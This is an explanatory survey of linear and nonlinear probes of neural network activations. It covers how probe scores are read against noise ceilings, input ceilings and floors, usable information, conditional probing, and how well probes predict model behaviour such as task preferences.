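# Linear and nonlinear probes of model representations: how far each falls short of the ceiling, and whether the decoder or the data is to blame

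## What is a probe, and what separates a linear one from a nonlinear one?

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out what can be learned from those numbers alone. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If a probe can tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones using only a language model's internal state, that state carries information about sentiment. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. Researchers now use probes to study what language models represent, and as detectors of unwanted behaviour that need little compute.

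### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's processing of these tokens into three phases. First, an embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is usually in the thousands. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Finally, an unembedding step turns the last vector into a probability for each possible next token.

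Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there, so that, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

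Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means the vector at one layer and one token position. A 32-layer model processing a 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 activations, and anyone who trains a probe has to choose which to use.

Because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, the activation at the tenth token cannot depend on the eleventh. Many studies therefore probe the last token of the prompt, where the activation can depend on the whole prompt, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Another option is to score every token and average the scores, which is how *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its basic linear probe.

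### The procedure, step by step

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations, before it starts writing, show how likely it is to solve a mathematics problem. Their experiment follows the usual steps.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights do not change, and no training signal from the probe reaches them.
2. Run the inputs and save the activations. The team saved residual-stream vectors from every layer, at the few formatting tokens that sit between the user's question and the model's reply.
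3. Give every input a label. Here the label was the share of correct answers over repeated attempts, 50 attempts for the smaller Qwen models and 5 for the more expensive GPT-OSS-20B.
4. Split the data. One set of competition problems gave 640 for training, 160 for validation and 2,975 for testing.
5. Fit a probe on the training problems for each combination of layer, token position and penalty strength (the penalty keeps the weights small).
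6. Pick the combination that does best on the validation problems, and score that one probe on the test problems, once.

Steps 4 and 6 are especially important. A linear probe with more coordinates than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its score on the training data is almost meaningless. Picking the best layer by test score would also inflate the result, because the best of a hundred noisy scores is partly luck.

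### How to read a score

Studies report several kinds of score, and the same figure means different things in each.

For a numerical target, the most informative measure is explained variance, R². It equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the true values from their mean. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0, according to the documentation for *r2_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. For example, predicting 3, 2, 1 when the true values are 1, 2, 3 gives an R² of −3.

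Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, whatever its slope. Suppose a probe predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for five inputs whose true values are 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The correlation is 0.8. The squared deviations of the true values from their mean of 3 add up to 10, and the squared errors add up to 4, so R² is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The best linear rescaling of the predictions turns them into 1.4, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6, which reduces the sum of squared errors to 3.6 and raises R² to 0.64, the square of r. So r = 0.8 means that the best linear fit to the predictions would explain 64% of the variance, but the predictions themselves may explain much less. Doubling all five predictions, for example, leaves r at 0.8 but lowers R² to −5.3. Some papers instead report Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks and measures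 only how well the predictions match the order of the true values.

For a yes-or-no target, the usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, then five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

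An AUROC of 0.6 is poor, but an R² of 0.6 is often respectable. If the two classes are equally common and the probe's scores within each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to about 3% of the variance in the label, and an R² of 0.6 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96.

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant:

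s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

In regression, s(x) is the prediction itself. In classification, the probe predicts yes when s(x) exceeds a threshold, or converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). This function is curved, but the probe still counts as linear because the function preserves the order of the examples and the flat boundary between yes and no. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. The probe is linear because raising a coordinate by one unit always changes the score by that coordinate's weight (w₇ for coordinate 7), whatever the values of the other coordinates.

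Several methods can find w. The formulas for the first three below come from scikit-learn's *Linear Models*. In them, X is the table of training activations and y is the list of labels.

- Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, ‖Xw − y‖².
- Ridge regression minimises ‖Xw − y‖² + α‖w‖², where a larger α shrinks the weights and makes them less sensitive to noise.
- Logistic regression chooses the weights under which the observed yes-or-no labels are most probable, usually with a similar penalty.
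- Difference of means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, w = μ₁ − μ₀.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance within the classes, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which plays down directions in which examples of the same class already vary a lot.

The last two agree when activations vary equally in every direction, which they do not in real models. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much the choice matters. They trained probes to separate factual from hallucinated answers, across three models and three datasets, on activations with about 4,000 coordinates. The difference of means reached an average AUROC of 0.834, LDA with a stabilised covariance estimate 0.920, logistic regression without a penalty 0.928, and logistic regression with one 0.952.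 All four are linear probes. If they had tried only the difference of means, its lower score could easily have been mistaken for proof that the signal needed a nonlinear probe. Their datasets pair correct with incorrect answers under controlled conditions, so the exact gaps may not carry over to text that a model writes freely. Still, a report that "a linear probe scored 0.83" needs to include how the probe was fitted.

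### Nonlinear probes

Unlike a linear probe, a nonlinear probe allows the effect of a coordinate to level off, reverse, or depend on the value of another coordinate.

- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network. It computes many weighted sums, bends each one (for instance by setting negative values to zero), and then adds up the results. Lugoloobi's team used one layer of 256 such units.
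- Kernel methods predict from the similarity between a new activation and the training activations, often with a similarity that fades with distance.
- Boosted trees add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.
- Nearest neighbours looks up the training activations closest to the new one and takes the average or majority of their labels.

Polynomial probes introduce nonlinearity more gradually. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, treat the linear probe as the first in a series. The degree-1 probe uses the coordinates, the degree-2 probe adds their squares and pairwise products, and so on.

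A nonlinear probe's extra flexibility requires more parameters. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, an MLP with 256 hidden units has a little over a million, and a full degree-2 polynomial has about 8.4 million. A penalty or early stopping can limit overfitting, and parameter counts are only a rough guide to how much data a method needs, but few probing datasets have a million labelled examples. Careful studies therefore tend to compare several types of probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and MLPs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, and used validation scores to choose among them.

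Linear probes remain the default partly for practical reasons. Fitting one with the standard losses is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a false optimum. Lee and Kondor add that a linear probe is hard to mistake for a network that solves the task by itself, which is a concern whenever a nonlinear probe succeeds. Linear probes are also the default because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If that is right, a linear probe is the natural tool. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 447 papers using the phrase in 2025, and many of the works they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools. They argue that the claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, so it is a weak reason to skip the comparison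 with a nonlinear probe.

### Two kinds of target

Some probes predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, which borough of New York an address belongs to, or how hard students find a question. These labels exist before the model runs. Other probes predict what the model will do, so someone has to run the model and record the outcome to get the labels.

Lugoloobi and colleagues labeled the same competition problems in two ways, by human difficulty, estimated from the results of students who sat the exams, and by the model's own success rate. Linear probes ranked the problems by human difficulty with Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but by the model's success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. Noisy labels account for some of this gap. If GPT-OSS-20B solves a problem half the time, a success rate estimated from five attempts is typically off by about 0.22. The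 Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem, which cuts the typical error to about 0.07, but their probes still reached only 0.64, so noise probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

Probes can sometimes predict a model's behaviour well. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between two tasks at a time, and used the choices to score how strongly each model favoured each task. A ridge probe, fitted on 4,000 tasks and tested on 1,000 others, predicted these scores with r ≈ 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B, or about 75% and 89% of the variance after the best linear correction. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), the target is the number of tokens left in the model's answer.

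*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) separates behavioural targets that are properties of the current run, such as its final answer, from those that are properties of many possible runs, such as how often the model would give the same answer if asked again. The distinction matters for scoring because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. A probe on the prompt cannot predict the outcome of those random choices, though it might predict the average over many runs quite well.

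### The puzzle of a middling score

Suppose a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.6 on held-out data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that such a number has no fixed meaning until one knows how much simple features of the input already predict (a floor) and how much any predictor could achieve (a ceiling). If the ceiling for the full input is well above 0.6, the gap has at least three possible explanations. The activations given to the probe may lack the information, they may contain it in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or a weighted sum may be able to extract it but the training set was too small to find the right weights. The first calls for trying another layer or token position, the second for a nonlinear probe, and the third for more labels.

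Swapping in a nonlinear probe can mislead as a test for nonlinear signal in the activations. With GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probe predicted the success rate with a correlation of 0.40, while their MLP reached only 0.11. With suitable weights, an MLP of that kind can imitate any linear probe almost perfectly, so it didn't do worse for lack of expressive power. The problem was in the fitting, and 640 training problems is very few for a network of that size. The result doesn't show whether the activations hold a nonlinear signal that a larger training set would have brought out.

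## What is the ceiling, and how is the gap to it measured?

A ceiling is the best score that any predictor could reach given some stated information. In studies of probes, the word refers to at least four quantities:

- the perfect score, an R² or accuracy of 1;
- the noise ceiling, the best score that the repeatability of the labels allows;
- the input ceiling, the best score that any predictor could reach from everything the model received;
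- the best score that any decoder has so far reached from the activations.

The last of these is only a lower bound on the true ceiling, because an untried decoder might do better. An R² of 0.6 can be close to one of these ceilings and far below another, so anyone who claims that a probe "nearly reaches the ceiling" has to specify which one.

### Noise in the labels

The noise ceiling comes from neuroscience, where the same picture shown twice to the same person produces two different brain scans. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* divides the brain's response into a part that recurs when the experiment is repeated and a part that varies. A model of the pictures can explain only the recurring part, so its R² cannot reach 1.

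In *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (2019), Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues define the noise ceiling as the expected score of the true model given unlimited training data. One common way to estimate it is to split the repeated measurements into two halves and correlate them. The correlation ρ understates how repeatable the full set is because each half has only half the data. The formula 2ρ/(1 + ρ) corrects for this. For example, ρ = 0.6 gives 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. If the noise in the two halves is independent, 75% of the variance in the full set is repeatable, so the highest possible R² is 0.75 and the highest possible correlation is its square root, about 0.87.

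The same reasoning applies to a probe that predicts how often a model solves a problem. Suppose the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. Estimating each rate from n attempts adds noise with an average variance of 1/(6n). The noise ceiling is the true variance divided by the total variance, or n/(n + 2). It is 0.33 with one attempt per problem, 0.71 with five and 0.96 with fifty. An R² of 0.6 would therefore be 84% of the ceiling with five attempts per problem, but 62% with fifty.

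For categories, disagreement between raters likewise sets a ceiling. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimates it from how inconsistently people label the same faces. If 70 of 100 viewers call a face angry, a predictor that sees only the face can match at most 70 of the 100 labels.

A noise ceiling does not account for the size of the training set or the fitting method, and Lage-Castellanos and colleagues note that a more realistic version would include both. It also does not account for how much information the input contains about the labels, which can be perfectly repeatable and still hard to predict. In Garg's example from chemistry, the labels were the energies of two electron orbitals, which a quantum-chemical program had computed for each molecule. Rerunning the program should return the same energies, so the noise ceiling is close to 1,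 but the best decoders reached an R² of only 0.63 and 0.69 from the full set of molecular descriptors.

### Why activations cannot hold more than the input

The input ceiling applies to every probe because of the data-processing inequality. A probe g reads an activation Φ(x) of the input x, so running the frozen model on x and then applying g is itself a way to predict the target from x. The best predictor from x must therefore do at least as well as the best probe.

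Information theory states this in terms of mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a target T and an input X,

I(T; Φ(X)) ≤ I(T; X).

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, an early language model, and concluded that its activations can carry no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. The argument requires the activations to depend only on the stated input. An activation halfway through a model's answer also depends on the tokens the model has randomly sampled so far, so those tokens must count as input. Brain recordings don't meet the condition. In Garg's analysis of neurons recorded during arm movements, the neurons may respond to things that nobody measured, so a ceiling computed from the measured variables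 does not limit the probe.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when different inputs always produce different activations, because the activation then identifies the input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that this holds with probability one for standard transformer language models with random starting weights and ordinary training. The activation at the last token alone identifies the whole prompt. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same last-token activation. The proof has exceptions, such as models whose weights or activations are rounded to a few bits, or models that give two tokens identical embeddings.

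They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States (2026)* concludes from this that the text has a single correct reconstruction, and that the practical difficulty is computing it efficiently.

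The first possible explanation for a middling score, that the activations lack the information, is therefore almost never literally true for the last token of a prompt, though there may be no decoder anyone could realistically fit that would extract the information. It can be literally true for an earlier token, because that token's activation cannot depend on later text.

The inequality can also help detect poor fitting. An activation identifies the word at its position, so it must carry at least as much information about that word's part of speech as a fixed word vector does. Pimentel and colleagues estimated both quantities in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 neural-network probes each time. In six of the languages, BERT's activations appeared to carry less information than the word vectors, by up to 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the part of speech. Since this is impossible,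 they attributed the result to the difficulty of learning the right functions from a finite training set.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg turns the input ceiling into a measuring scale. The researcher first declares some restricted information O, such as the spelling of a place name, and the full information I that the model received. For a target T,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

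headroom = ceiling − floor.

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target among inputs with the same O, and E averages it over inputs. The floor is therefore the R² of the best possible predictor that uses only O, and the ceiling is the same for I. A badly fitted probe can score below the floor. The name means that a score has to exceed it before it is evidence of anything beyond O. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

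U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

An R² of 0.6 gives U = 0.2 if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, but about 0.92 if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.65.

Computing a ceiling exactly requires knowing how the data were generated, so Garg trained small transformers on a simulated task. Each input gave the estimates from 32 studies of the same effect, along with each estimate's sampling variance σ², the uncertainty due to the study's limited sample. The true effect also varied between studies, with a variance τ² that the input did not include. The model had to predict the overall effect, and doing this well requires weighting each study by 1/(σ² + τ²). The model therefore has to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates.

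The main probe target was the logarithm of the total weight. The restricted information was the sampling variances alone, so the headroom was how much a predictor could gain by inferring τ². Garg then tested the models on shifted data in which sampling noise was larger and accounted for most of the scatter. The largest model, with about 794,000 parameters, had the following results.

| Target | Data | Floor | Probe R² | Ceiling | Share recovered (U) |
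|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of total weight | As in training | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Log of total weight | Shifted | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| τ² | As in training | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| τ² | Shifted | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

For the total weight, the probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 of the headroom on familiar data and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82 on shifted data. This share stayed about the same even though the raw score fell by more than a third, from 0.64 to 0.40. Most of the drop occurred because the shifted data contain less information about τ².

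This doesn't mean that the model coped equally well with the shift. Its prediction error rose twelvefold, to about twice that of an ideal predictor that knows the true τ². On familiar data the two errors had been within 3% of each other. Part of the deterioration was unavoidable, because no predictor could have inferred τ² well from the shifted data. Garg did not compute the best error achievable without knowing τ², so how much was unavoidable is unknown.

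### Two ways for headroom to vanish

A probe cannot do better than the floor when there is no headroom, which happens in two ways. Z is the hidden variable (here τ²), and X is the additional evidence about it (here the studies' estimates).

Under weak target sensitivity, the target hardly depends on Z, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. If changing Z by one unit changes the target by at most L, the headroom is at most E[L² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T). Under weak identification, the target may depend strongly on Z, but X contains little information about Z beyond what O provides, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. If changing Z can change the target by at most M, the headroom is at most M² · I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T)), where I(X; Z | O) is that additional information in nats.

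In the simulated studies, the headroom for the total weight (the ceiling minus the floor) shrank from 0.81 to 0.37. The ceiling fell by about 0.36 because of weak identification, and the floor rose by 0.08, so weak identification accounts for roughly four-fifths of the loss.

Raw scores can mislead on real data when floors differ. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, for a quantity that depends on how deeply a gene was sequenced and how much its activity really varies between cells. The floor was the R² reached from sequencing depth alone. On a dataset of 10,000 human cells, the probe reached an R² of 0.81, and the floor was 0.60. On a dataset of 20,000 cells from several donors, the probe reached only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13. Both ceilings were about 0.97, so the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom between floor and ceiling,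 57% and 52%. On breast and lung datasets, the shares were 28% and 47%.

Those percentages probably understate what scGPT's activations contain. Its probes were given only 64 summary coordinates of each activation, whereas the decoders that set the ceiling received every feature, including two direct estimates of the cell-to-cell variation. Some of the gap to the ceiling may therefore come from the compression step or the decoder.

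### Published probes of language models

Garg applied the same scale to other researchers' published probes. To set the floors, Garg used decoders trained on fragments of the input text, without any language model. For the geography and date probes that Gurnee and Tegmark published in 2024, the fragments were strings of two to four letters from each name or headline. The probed models were Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

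| What the probe predicts | Floor from spelling | Probe R² (7B / 70B) | U (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Location of US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Location of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
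| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Spelling accounts for a surprising amount of the worldwide score, but the probes recover at least 70% of what remains. In New York, names often include a borough or a number, and the probes do no better than spelling alone. The larger model's score of 0.36 lies within the 95% confidence interval for the spelling floor, 0.29 to 0.37.

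The smaller model's score of 0.22 is below that interval. The activation at the end of a name should identify the name, so the best possible probe could not do worse than a decoder given only letter fragments. The shortfall must come from how the published probe decodes the activation. It was linear, while the floor used the best of several linear and nonlinear decoders. A score below the floor therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a map of the city.

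Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes can separate true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, a decoder that saw only the wording did little better than chance. On two datasets that compare the sizes of numbers, it was right 97% and 99% of the time, so high accuracy from a probe trained and tested on either one is weak evidence that the probe detects more than wording. Transfer between datasets is stronger evidence. After training on both number datasets, the published probes judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% for the wording-only decoder.

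Transfer can also fail. A wording decoder trained on statements that one number was larger than another got every answer wrong when the test statements used "smaller", because the cues had reversed. The published probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was right only 7% of the time, and the one on the 70-billion-parameter version was right 55% of the time. Garg does not compute U in such cases, because a floor far below chance does not measure what can be inferred from the text.

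The probes for user attributes did worst. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Predicting them from the wording of the conversations alone gave 92% to 98%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text contained clues to those attributes by design. The result leaves open whether the model represents its users. U is also unstable when there is little headroom. For education, a probe one percentage point below the floor has a U of −0.24. The result of another audit, of a model trained on the board game Othello, depended on how the researchers had encoded the target.

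In all the language-model audits except Othello, where the moves fully determine the board, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1. A city's name determines its location, but a decoder trained only on the names and locations of other places cannot work out exactly where an unfamiliar city is. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive U. The estimated floors can make U too high, because a stronger text decoder would raise them.

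Estimated ceilings have a related weakness, which the simulated studies reveal because the exact ceiling is known. With only linear decoders, the estimated ceiling for the total weight was 0.63, compared with the exact 0.82. A linear probe of the model's last layer scored 0.60, so it seemed to recover 95% of the headroom, but it recovered only about 73% when measured against the exact ceiling. The 95% means that a linear probe does almost as well on the activations as another linear decoder does on the input features. It is little evidence of how much a better decoder could extract from either.

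### Usable information

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract, so it is a poor guide to what a probe can do. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a code that assigns each sentence a unique integer. The integer carries exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as BERT's activations do, but nobody would expect a simple probe to be able to use it.

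Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the possible values y of the target, and pays a penalty of −log f(y), which is large when it gave the true value a low probability. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest when it sees nothing. The V-information is the reduction:

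I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information equals the best linear R² multiplied by the variance of the target. An ordinary linear probe score is therefore an estimate of usable information.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. An encrypted message and its decrypted text carry the same information about the sender's plans, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted text. A network's layers can similarly turn raw text into a form that a linear probe can read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information (2026)* points out that activations that encode a target in a highly nonlinear way can have high total information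 but low usable information.

A linear probe on a model's activations often beats a linear probe on its input, even though the activations cannot contain more information than the input. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the inequality limits the best predictor of any kind, while the comparison involves only linear ones.

### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe's score with a separate baseline can hide what the activations add. Suppose a layer encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe on that layer would score worse than a baseline that looks it up for each word, even though the layer contains information the baseline lacks.

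Hewitt and colleagues avoid this with conditional probing, which trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline joined to the activations. The difference between the two scores measures what the activations add for that family of predictors. They tested it on ELMo, an older language model with two layers that use context, and used its context-free word vectors as the baseline. When the baseline and each layer were probed separately, the first layer gave 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the baseline, and the second gave 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.20. This halved the gap between the layers, from 0.04 bits to 0.02, because half of it came from information that the word vectors already supplied.

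*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate (2026)* uses the same idea to test claims of hidden knowledge in models that generate human movement by refining a rough estimate step by step. A linear probe on the last layer predicted the balance of the finished movement better than the balance computed from the model's current estimate did. The layer could hold the same information as the estimate in a form that is easier to read, so this result alone doesn't show that the layer contains anything the estimate lacks. Evidence of hidden knowledge requires a probe of the layer to predict balance better than an equally flexible probe of the estimate, or to improve that probe's predictions when the two are combined.

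Conditional probing still needs a ceiling to show whether a smaller gain means a less informative representation. In Garg's simulated studies, the gain from adding activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31 under the shift. The headroom, also estimated with linear decoders, fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the activations supplied about 95% of it both before and after the shift. The gain roughly halved because there was only about half as much left to add.

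### The gap between linear and nonlinear probes

V-information also precisely defines the difference between linear and nonlinear probes. For a numerical target, it is the best R² the nonlinear family could reach minus the best R² the linear family could reach, both with unlimited training data. An experiment measures the difference in R² between two probes fitted on a limited sample, which can be very different from this value.

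Two further terms keep these apart. The approximation gap is the distance from the ceiling to the best score that a family of decoders could reach with unlimited data. The estimation gap is the further distance from that score to the one the fitted probe gets. For any probe,

ceiling − score = approximation gap + estimation gap.

Imagine activations from which a perfect decoder could reach an R² of 0.80.

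| Decoder | Best possible R² | R² after fitting | Approximation gap | Estimation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| MLP | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The MLP loses the comparison by 0.05, although the activations contain nonlinear signal worth 0.10. With enough data the order would reverse.

This affects how to read studies that treat the best decoder tried as the ceiling. *Heard but Not Heeded (2026)* examined how models that take in speech represent qualities of a voice beyond the words. Across 19 layers, an MLP's accuracy minus a linear probe's ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 percentage points and averaged −1.0. The paper concludes that the linear scores are close to the limit of what any decoder could extract. The figures rule out a large benefit from switching to that MLP at that sample size, but they are weaker evidence about how much information the activations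 contain. As in Lugoloobi's experiment, an MLP that scores 4.1 points below a linear probe must have lost several points in the fitting, and that loss could hide a nonlinear signal of similar size.

For the same reason, a fitted MLP's score is not an upper limit for linear probes. *Internal Planning in Language Models (2025)* treats it as one because a linear probe is a special case of an MLP. The best possible MLP does score at least as well as the best possible linear probe, but in the speech study the fitted linear probes usually beat the fitted MLPs.

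A positive gap can also mislead if the two decoders differ in more than linearity. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed (2026)* defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of an MLP minus that of the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding step to an earlier layer. The paper treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But only the MLP is trained on labelled examples, so a trained linear probe might close much of the gap. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by using a linear decoder requires comparing the MLP with a linear probe trained on the same examples and tuned with the same care.

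## How well do linear probes predict what a model will do?

When a probe predicts the model's own behaviour, the rest of the network is already a decoder that reaches the ceiling, because it computes that behaviour from the activations.

### The network as its own decoder

Suppose someone saves the activations at every position of layer 31 in a 62-layer model. Running them through layers 32 to 62 gives exactly the model's next-token probabilities. Predicting behaviour that takes many tokens, such as solving an equation, takes more computation because each new token has to pass through all 62 layers. Repeating the run enough times gives an estimate of the chance of any outcome to any desired precision. If the outcome is whether the answer is correct, the decoder also needs an answer key.

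The ceiling for predicting a probability is therefore an R² of 1, but the ceiling for predicting a single sampled outcome is lower. Suppose a model picks task A with probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. Its choices have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is due to chance, so no predictor can explain more than 64% of the variance.

A probe receives much less input than the rest of the network and does much less computation. On Gemma-3-27B, a probe reads 5,376 numbers from one position, while the next layer receives that many from every position and is followed by many more layers. Nikolaou's team proved that the last token's activation almost always identifies the whole prompt, so reading only that position need not lose any information. But a linear probe has to compute with a single weighted sum what the model may compute over dozens of layers.

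### Predicting which tasks a model prefers

Gilg and colleagues' study of preferences in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B allows a rough estimate of how far a behavioural probe falls short of the ceiling. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026), describes the procedure for Gemma in detail.

Each prompt showed the model two tasks and asked it to choose one and complete it. The 10,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers used the choices to fit a utility μ for each task, so that the probability of choosing A over B was as close as possible to Φ(μ_A − μ_B), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under this formula, the chance of choosing A is 50% when the utilities are equal and 84% when A's is higher by 1. Each task appeared in about 15 comparisons, mostly with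 tasks of similar estimated utility.

The probe had to predict a task's utility from the layer 31 activation at the token that opens the model's reply, on a prompt that contained only that task. The prompt gave the model nothing to choose between, so its remaining layers would not output the utility. In principle, a decoder could still predict the utility perfectly by recovering the task's text from the activation, putting it into choice prompts and running the model on them.

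A linear probe trained with ridge regression on 10,000 tasks predicted the model's fitted utilities for 2,000 new tasks with a correlation of r = 0.86. It correctly predicted 77% of the model's choices between two tasks. The fitted utilities agree with only about 87% of those choices, so the probe covered 27 of the roughly 37 percentage points between guessing (50%) and the best score that the utilities allow.

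### How close the preference probe comes to its ceiling

The 2026 report also describes three repeats of the preference measurement with different random seeds. The new utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.94. If the errors in the runs are independent and equally large, 94% of the variance is repeatable, which is the noise ceiling. After the best linear correction, the probe explains 0.86² ≈ 74% of the total variance, or 0.74/0.94 ≈ 79% of the repeatable variance.

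The 79% figure assumes that the repeat runs' errors were independent. If the runs shared some errors, 0.94 would overstate the repeatable share, and the probe would reach more than 79% of its ceiling. The figure also assumes that the test utilities were as noisy as the repeats, but they came from a separate round of comparisons on new tasks, which may have been noisier or cleaner.

The probe explains about 20 percentage points less variance than this ceiling allows. Finer tuning of the ridge probe seems unlikely to close much of that gap. When Gilg and colleagues varied the penalty about twentyfold, the validation correlation stayed between 0.862 and 0.870. Probes at three token positions around the end of Gemma's prompt also gave correlations within 0.01 of each other. Gilg and colleagues did not try other kinds of probe, so we don't know whether a nonlinear one would do better. The Qwen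 probe may have little room to improve. It explains 89% of the variance, which would be about 95% of the ceiling if Qwen's utilities were as repeatable as Gemma's.

### Preferences, topics and wording

Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and fiction to harmful requests, so a probe could score well just by recognising the topic. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained probes on all topics but one and tested them on the one left out. The probes' correlation fell only from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen. On unfamiliar topics, the probes still explain about 70% of the variance for Gemma and 76% for Qwen.

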